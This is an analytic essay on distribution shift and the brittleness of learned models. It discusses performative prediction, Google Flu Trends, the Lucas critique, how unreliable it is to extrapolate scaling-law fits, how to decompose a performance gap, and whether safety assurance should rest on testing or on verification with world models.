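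### When retraining settles

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) ask what happens if an institution keeps retraining a model on data that the model has influenced. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They write D(θ) for the data distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ. Each retraining finds the best model for the data that the previous model produced:

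θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this ratio is below 1. Here ε limits how far the data distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and a larger γ means the loss rises more steeply away from its minimum.

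Suppose a website publishes an estimate θ of the price of a certain kind of bicycle, and buyers and sellers take it as a guide, so that the average price becomes 10 + εθ. With squared error, the best prediction is the average, and β equals γ, so the condition is simply ε < 1. Starting from θ = 0, successive retrainings give:

| Strength of the reaction | Start | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
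| ε = 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 |
| ε = 1.2 | 0 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 |

With ε = 0.5, the estimates approach 20, where the prediction equals the average price. With ε = 1.2, each retraining changes the estimate more than the one before, and the estimates grow without limit. The model is then always out of date, however much data the website collects and however often it retrains.

Sometimes no stable model exists. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower, so retraining makes the model alternate forever between predicting 1 and predicting 0. A traffic app could cause something similar if all drivers avoided any road it predicted would be congested.

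A stable model also doesn't always have the lowest error. Suppose that when a model predicts a probability of 0.5 + θ for an event, the event's actual probability is 0.7 + 0.1θ. Retraining settles at a prediction of about 72%, which matches the actual probability. A prediction of 75% is too high, since the event then happens only 72.5% of the time, but it has a slightly lower squared error because it makes the outcome more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the lowest-error model are close together when the data react weakly to the model and the loss is well behaved.

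The convergence theorem needs all of its assumptions. If the loss does not curve enough to single out one best answer, retraining can fail to converge however weakly the data react to the model. Neural network losses usually violate this curvature assumption. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without it, but requires a stronger limit on how the data react. Retraining may well converge even without such a guarantee. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data, which is false if people gradually learn how to exploit the model or if outside conditions change at the same time.

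### Google Flu Trends

From 2008, Google used counts of web searches to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. Its estimates were available before the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which usually came about two weeks late. Engineers had chosen, from 50 million search terms, those that best matched 1,152 data points. Some terms, such as those about high-school basketball, matched only because they also peaked in winter, and the engineers removed them by hand. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season, and Google revised the model that year.

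Google's revised flu model overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that the model's estimate was more than double the CDC's, according to *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014). A simple forecast based on older CDC figures and the time of year had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google's model. Combining the two and correcting for Google's recent errors reduced the average error to 0.23.

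The most common explanation was that alarming news reports in the winter of 2012–13 made healthy people search for flu. These reports may have contributed, but the overestimates had begun more than a year earlier. *Mistaken Analysis* (Lazer, 2014) attributes the errors to the assumption that the relationship between flu and flu searches was constant, even though search technology was changing. Google announced in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting related search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. This is only a correlation, and outsiders could not test the explanation directly because Google never published its model's 45 search terms.

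If Lazer is right, Google caused the shift through changes to its search engine, not through its flu estimates. The case is therefore not a clear example of performative prediction, and the feedback that can keep retraining from settling on a stable model was probably weak. The CDC supplied new labels every week, and one week's error helped predict the next week's, so regular recalibration would have removed much of the problem. Google instead kept largely the same model from 2009 until October 2013. The case is better evidence of poor maintenance than of a flaw that maintenance could not fix.

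### Modelling the reaction

When people react to the model, its owner can try to model their reaction. The bicycle website's owners could see that raising their estimate by 10 raised the average price by 5, infer that ε is 0.5, and move directly to 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. They would be learning from their own interventions, as an agent that learns by acting does.

Lucas proposed a remedy of this kind for economic policy. Economists would describe a policy as a rule with known parameters λ and estimate how people's behaviour θ(λ) depends on λ, instead of treating θ as fixed. In the inflation example, such a model includes expected inflation and correctly predicts that a permanent rise to 6% brings no lasting gain. The remedy works only if people know and understand the rule. Lucas thought nobody could reliably forecast how people would respond to a series of unannounced decisions.

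Lucas calculated how much firms' expectations could change the effect of an American investment tax credit. An earlier estimate had assumed that firms would treat the credit as permanent. If they instead expect it to last a year on average and then disappear for five, they hurry to invest while it lasts, and the credit has about 4.5 times the effect. Lucas expected a more realistic treatment of delays to reduce this figure somewhat.

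That calculation assumes that the theory of behaviour is right, and it does not show that the theory's parameters stay the same in practice. Lucas expected some of them, such as those that describe technology, to drift for other reasons. Later tests did not clearly favour his approach. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, found that some models built on people's expectations were less stable across changes in monetary policy than models fitted to past patterns. But Lindé (2001) used simulated economies to show that, in samples of realistic size, a common statistical test often fails to detect the instability Lucas described, so a fitted model that passes the test may still be unstable. A model of behaviour can stay accurate after a change of policy that makes a fitted curve fail, but only if it correctly describes how people form their expectations.

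## What would show that the brittleness is fundamental

Lindé's warning about weak statistical tests also applies to brittleness, because an experiment supports a claim only if its result would be unlikely if the claim were false. The no-guarantee, comparative and persistence claims imply different results, so each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
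|---|---|---|
| No-guarantee | A proof that two worlds with the same training data require different answers | A proof that some method has low error under every shift, using training data alone |
| Comparative | Learned models lose more than mechanistic rivals that have the same information, over many shifts chosen in advance | Learned models lose as little as those rivals, or less |
| Persistence | The gap in new environments levels off above zero as data, variety, scale and updating increase, although people or other models do better | The gap keeps shrinking, or a cheap update removes it |

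Experiments can't settle the no-guarantee claim, because it covers every conceivable shift, and a model that has worked under a hundred shifts may fail under the next one. The two-worlds argument already proves the claim for inputs that never occur in training, so the open question is how often users meet a shift that makes their model fail. To help answer it, a hospital could review its records of ten years of changes to equipment, codes and treatment rules, and count how many reversed a relationship that a model might have used. The claim is true whether the hospital finds 2 or 50 reversals among 200 changes, but it matters far more if there are 50.

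Showing that learned models are more brittle than mechanistic ones requires comparing the two with the same information, on the same test cases and against the same record of what happened. Comparisons so far rarely meet all these conditions. In Fokoué's simulation, only one predictor had access to the variable that mattered, and in the weather studies, the ranking for heat records reversed when researchers changed the record used to score the forecasts. Researchers also need to report accuracy after the shift, not just how far it dropped.

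### Extrapolating from three model sizes

The persistence claim is about a trend. Suppose researchers train models of relative size 1, 10 and 100 and measure shift gaps of 20, 15 and 12 points. The gap shrinks by 5 points and then by 3, which is 0.6 times as much. If each further tenfold increase in size produces 0.6 times the previous reduction, the remaining reductions add up to 3 × 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 4.5 points, and the gap levels off at 7.5. Someone who holds the persistence claim could cite this floor as evidence.

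If the gaps are 20, 12 and 7.2 points instead, the steps are 8 and 4.8. The ratio is again 0.6, but the remaining steps now add up to 7.2 points, so the gap shrinks to zero.

For any three gaps g₁, g₂ and g₃ at sizes that grow by a constant factor, the same assumption gives

floor = (g₁g₃ − g₂²) / (g₁ + g₃ − 2g₂)

In the first series, the floor is 15/2 = 7.5. The denominator is the difference between the two steps, which is often small, so a small error in one gap can change the floor a lot. If the last gap is 13 points instead of 12, the floor is 11.7. If it is 11, the floor is −5, so very large models would be more accurate after the shift than before it, which is impossible if the shift makes the task harder.

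Measurement errors of one point are normal. If a model scores 90% before the shift and 78% after it, with 1,000 test cases each time, the 12-point gap has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The random seed used in training adds further variation.

The constant ratio between steps is also only an assumption. The first series fits the curve 7.5 + 12.5 × N^(−0.22), where N is the model's size. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of published scaling formulas, lists several of this type, with a constant added to a power of the size. But a curve with no floor, on which each gap is about 0.775 times the one before, passes within half a point of the same data:

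| Model size | Gap if the floor is 7.5 | Gap if there is no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| 100 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| 10,000 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.1 | 4.3 |

The curves differ by less than a point at ten times the largest size measured, and by about 4 points at ten thousand times that size, so three measurements can't show which curve is right. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns more generally that the formula of a scaling law may be an artefact of overly constrained fits.

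A fit can even support the wrong conclusion. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) studies how the effort needed to keep a model within a safety target grows with the model's capability. If the exponent is below 1, scaling helps. In an invented case, the effort for one risk grows with an exponent of 1.15, but a fit to the observable sizes gives 0.91. An observer would conclude that scaling helps, although this risk eventually outgrows the developers' capacity to control it.

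Real trends are often less regular than these. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed results on 46 language tasks. On just 18 of them (39%), scores improved predictably as models got better at predicting text. On the others, scores fell, rose and fell again, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend. Trends also varied with the set-up. On one set of common-sense questions, the trend was irregular in one research project and smooth in another that used a different number of answer choices. On a set of yes/no questions, one project found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of ability. A shift gap could look flat for the same reason. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two projects and think better methods may make trends more reliable.

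### Which trend to measure

Researchers can conclude from the same results that brittleness persists or that it disappears, depending on whether they subtract one error from another or divide them. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022) tested translation models on 14 sets of text, many of them unlike the training data, and found that as the training data grew, the loss fell at a similar rate on most of the sets. *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models* (2024) likewise found that forecasting models do worse on unfamiliar data but improve on it by a consistent ratio as they scale.

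If a model errs on 10% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones, and scaling divides both error rates by four, the rates fall to 2.5% and 7.5%. The gap between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5, but the model still errs three times as often on unfamiliar cases. A hospital that counts misdiagnoses would consider this a large improvement, but it might not satisfy a regulator who wants the system to be equally safe at every hospital.

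Averages can hide a gap that grows as models get larger. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that researchers typically measure scaling on test sets that combine many kinds of text. They found that larger models trained on the same amount of data had wider gaps between some varieties of English, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). The persistence claim may therefore hold for some groups of users but not others.

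The result also depends on what the developers increase. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) examined more than 700 prediction tasks involving chemical elements or crystal structures absent from the training data. In most of them, the test materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. In the tasks with poor results, most test materials lay outside those regions, and a larger training set or longer training helped little or even did harm. This supports the persistence claim for more data and training of the same kind, but it does not show what more varied data would do. In the image experiments, adding drawings more than doubled accuracy on drawings.

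But adding drawings addresses a shift the developers already know about. To find out whether models get better at handling shifts nobody anticipated, researchers could train on data from 5, 10, 20 and 40 hospitals and measure the gap each time at hospitals that supplied no data. If the gap shrinks as hospitals are added, more varied training data helps even at hospitals it doesn't include.

A gap that stops shrinking does not establish the persistence claim by itself either, because the inputs at the new hospitals may contain less information about the disease, in which case every method will do worse there. The gap is evidence of a limit on learned models only if people or mechanistic models do better with the same inputs. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers have hardly explored which capabilities scale alone cannot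 provide.

### Other explanations for a gap

A new test may be harder as well as different. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates a change in the mix of cases from a change in the rule that connects inputs to outcomes. It compares the old distribution P and the new distribution Q using a shared mix S, which contains kinds of case that occur in both:

increase in error = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

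R_P and R_Q are the model's error rates for each kind of case before and after the shift, and E averages over the mix of cases named in its subscript. The middle term measures the change in the rule, and the other two measure the change in the mix.

For example, suppose a model errs on 5% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, and 20% of cases are hard. Its total error is 10%. After the shift, 60% of cases are hard and the error on them rises to 40%, while the error on easy cases stays at 5%, so the total error is 26%. If the shared mix is 40% hard, moving from the original mix to the shared one adds 5 points, the higher error on hard cases adds 4, and moving from the shared mix to the new one adds 7. Of the 16 extra points, 12 come from the larger share of hard cases and 4 from a relationship that no longer holds. Someone who attributed the whole gap to shortcuts would overstate their effect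 by a factor of four.

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) presents a similar method that also calculates how uncertain each part is. The method assumes that the old and new inputs cover the same range, so it does not apply when a hospital that has treated only adults starts treating children. It also can't yet analyse images or text directly.

Leaked test data can distort the gap in either direction. Training on the new test's questions makes the gap look too small. If a model has instead trained on the old test's questions, its score there may be inflated by 10 points, which creates a 10-point gap even though no relationship has changed. The contamination experiment with Olmo suggests that such effects can be large.

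A model's drop in accuracy on new data is better evidence of brittleness if humans mostly avoid the same drop. Lohn lists word error rates for Deep Speech 2, an early neural speech recogniser, and for human listeners. Compared with clear recordings of people reading aloud, the system's error rate was 17.7 percentage points higher for speakers with Indian accents, and the human listeners' was 16.3 points higher. For speakers with accents from other Commonwealth countries, the increase was 9.7 points for the system and 2.3 points for the listeners. The system's 9.7-point increase is therefore better evidence of brittleness than its 17.7-point increase. The choice of listeners matters too, since people who grew up with an Indian accent would presumably have made fewer errors with the Indian-accented speech.

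The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a clearer case, in which a racing drone controlled by reinforcement learning beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a slight change to the racetrack, the human champions easily won. Since people coped with the change, it can't have made the task impossibly hard.

A physical or theoretical baseline can serve the same purpose, as the perfect forecast of the average did for record-breaking weather.

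Finally, researchers sometimes decide that a test was out of distribution only after seeing the result. If they apply the label whenever a model fails, and assume that a successful model saw something similar in training, then "models fail out of distribution" becomes true by definition. In the materials tasks, researchers make the opposite mistake of using a rule of thumb to label tests as out of distribution when the training data cover them. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by measuring the distance between training and test cases before they look at any errors.

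### A test fixed in advance

A fair test would specify the distribution shift, the rival model and the definition of failure before anyone knows the results. Antibiotic dosing is a suitable task because its mechanism is well understood. Suppose two models predict the concentration of an antibiotic in a patient's blood from the dose, the patient's weight and age, and measurements of kidney function.

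- **Shift:** the researchers randomly choose 30 hospitals that will supply no training data, and decide to test the models on all of those hospitals' patients in the following year. The test data cannot leak, because they do not exist yet.
- **Rivals:** one team trains a neural network. Another takes standard equations for how the body distributes and removes a drug, and fits their constants to the same records. Pharmacists also make predictions for a random sample of the test patients.
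- **Failure:** a prediction fails if it is more than 25% away from the measured concentration. The researchers call the network brittle if it fails in fewer than 10% of cases at the original hospitals and its failure rate at the new ones is at least 10 points higher.
- **Trend:** the first team trains several copies of the network on data from 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 hospitals. It publishes its forecast for 80 hospitals before measuring that gap.
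- **Repair:** both teams then receive 200 measured cases from each new hospital and report how much of the loss an update removes.

If neither method is generally more brittle, the network should lose more than the equations at about 15 of the 30 hospitals. Chance alone would produce 21 or more only about 2% of the time, so that result would be good evidence that the network is more brittle than the equations on this task. This calculation treats the hospitals as independent. If they all bought the same new measuring device that year, they would provide far fewer than 30 independent comparisons.

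The persistence claim would gain support if the network's gap stayed at about 12 points as the number of training hospitals rose from 20 to 80, the equations had a gap of 3 points, and the update hardly helped. An update that removed most of the loss would count against the claim, even if the initial gap had not shrunk.

Choosing hospitals at random prevents the researchers from picking only shifts that networks find difficult. But a random sample will probably miss rare shifts. If one hospital in 100 changes drastically each year, there is a 74% chance that none of the 30 does. The test therefore measures brittleness under ordinary shifts, and the researchers would need separate tests for rare ones.

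Such tests are feasible. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reports small measurements that its researchers preregistered, on one family of open models with up to 72 billion parameters and a second family with up to 14 billion. They used only one training method for each risk, so the trends could differ under another.

### What follows for safety assurance

Regulators have to decide whether a system is safe before it faces the conditions in which it will be used. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that they can do this only if a causal theory connects test results to later performance. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, regulators can infer from Newton's second law that it will also protect them at lower speeds, where the deceleration, and so the force, is smaller. Similarly, if regulators know how body weight changes a drug's effect, they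 can infer from trial patients how the drug will affect future patients of similar weight.

Stanovsky and colleagues argue that no such theory exists for deep learning. They imagine a regulator who tests a talking toy on six requests, three dangerous and three harmless. All the dangerous requests happen to contain the word "help", and none of the harmless ones do. A model that refuses only the requests containing that word would pass the test and later explain how to build a bomb to a child who leaves the word out. They conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size predicts future behaviour. They propose that a human approve every decision in high-risk uses, however well the model scores, and that low-risk products carry warning labels.

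The example supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. Its six requests are a small sample, and they weren't drawn at random from what children ask. If a toy responds safely to 3,000 requests drawn at random from real use, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one request in 1,000, without knowing how the network works. This holds only as long as children keep making the same kinds of request. The regulator therefore needs to know how use may change, but not necessarily how the network reaches its answers.

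Crash tests also depend on more than Newton's law. If a car's airbag opens only in severe crashes, passengers could be protected at 50 km/h but injured at 30, so engineers also need to know how the airbag works. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that regulation of cars and drugs is imperfect, but they argue that when a drug causes harm, scientists can correct their theory, whereas deep learning has no theory to correct. This is too absolute, because researchers found a cause of their networks' errors by pasting lettering from one X-ray onto another, and a regulator could then test for that cause.

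Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, also consider tests alone insufficient. Their example is an autonomous car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver to intervene. They infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles under the same conditions. Even for those conditions, the inference is optimistic, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. For 95% confidence, the car would need to drive about three million miles without a failure. The presence of autonomous cars could also cause a shift that makes the evidence outdated, if human drivers get used to them and start to drive more aggressively around them.

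For the most critical systems, testing would take too long even if the data distribution didn't change. Lohn cites an aviation standard of one failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would require running 1,000 identical systems without a failure for about 340 years.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers of high-risk AI should instead provide three things: a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. World models can range from trained black-box simulators, through causal models that experts have checked, to descriptions that engineers have proved consistent with the laws of physics. They cite bridge building as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges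 built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

Sceptics reply that physical models also give only estimates. Engineers used formal verification to check the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof covered errors in the program's design, not the hardware or the landing. A proof about a drug-making machine or a chatbot would likewise depend on models of human bodies or societies that nobody can yet build, and on measurements nobody can yet make. Even a mature physical model can give the wrong uncertainty for its estimates, as the leading physics-based weather ensemble did for record heat.

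Dalrymple and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They write that a world model should include its own uncertainty, and that the strength of the guarantee should depend on that uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. They also argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

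Their other reply is weaker. They argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, people can create sufficiently accurate world models. But a system may act successfully on knowledge that no one can extract and check.

Both approaches therefore face the same difficulty, because a developer who relies on tests must assume that future cases will resemble the test cases, and one who relies on a proof must assume that the world model will still be right. The proof has an advantage when engineers can check its assumptions separately, for example by measuring how fast a car brakes on ice before it drives in traffic on an icy road. This advantage is small when the model of people's behaviour comes from the same records as the system's training data.

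Safety engineers often combine imperfect components. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million cases. A distribution shift can destroy that independence. If unusual fog makes each detector miss half of all pedestrians, both will miss the same pedestrian a quarter of the time if their errors in the fog are independent, and more often if they rely on the same shortcut. Handing control to a person helps only if someone is ready to take over, and Lohn points out that a car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger.

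Lohn suggests a more modest form of assurance. Certifiers would sort possible conditions by how far they are from the training data, estimate how often each will occur, and set a maximum failure rate for each. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 familiar cases, once in 100 slightly unfamiliar ones and in half of very unfamiliar ones. If these make up 99%, 0.9% and 0.1% of use, the system fails in about 7 cases in 10,000, and nearly three-quarters of those failures come from the very unfamiliar cases. A test on familiar data alone would show a failure rate of only 1 in 10,000. The certifiers could measure the failure rates in advance, but they would have to estimate how often very unfamiliar cases occur. If the true share is 1% instead of 0.1%, the system fails more than seven times as often.
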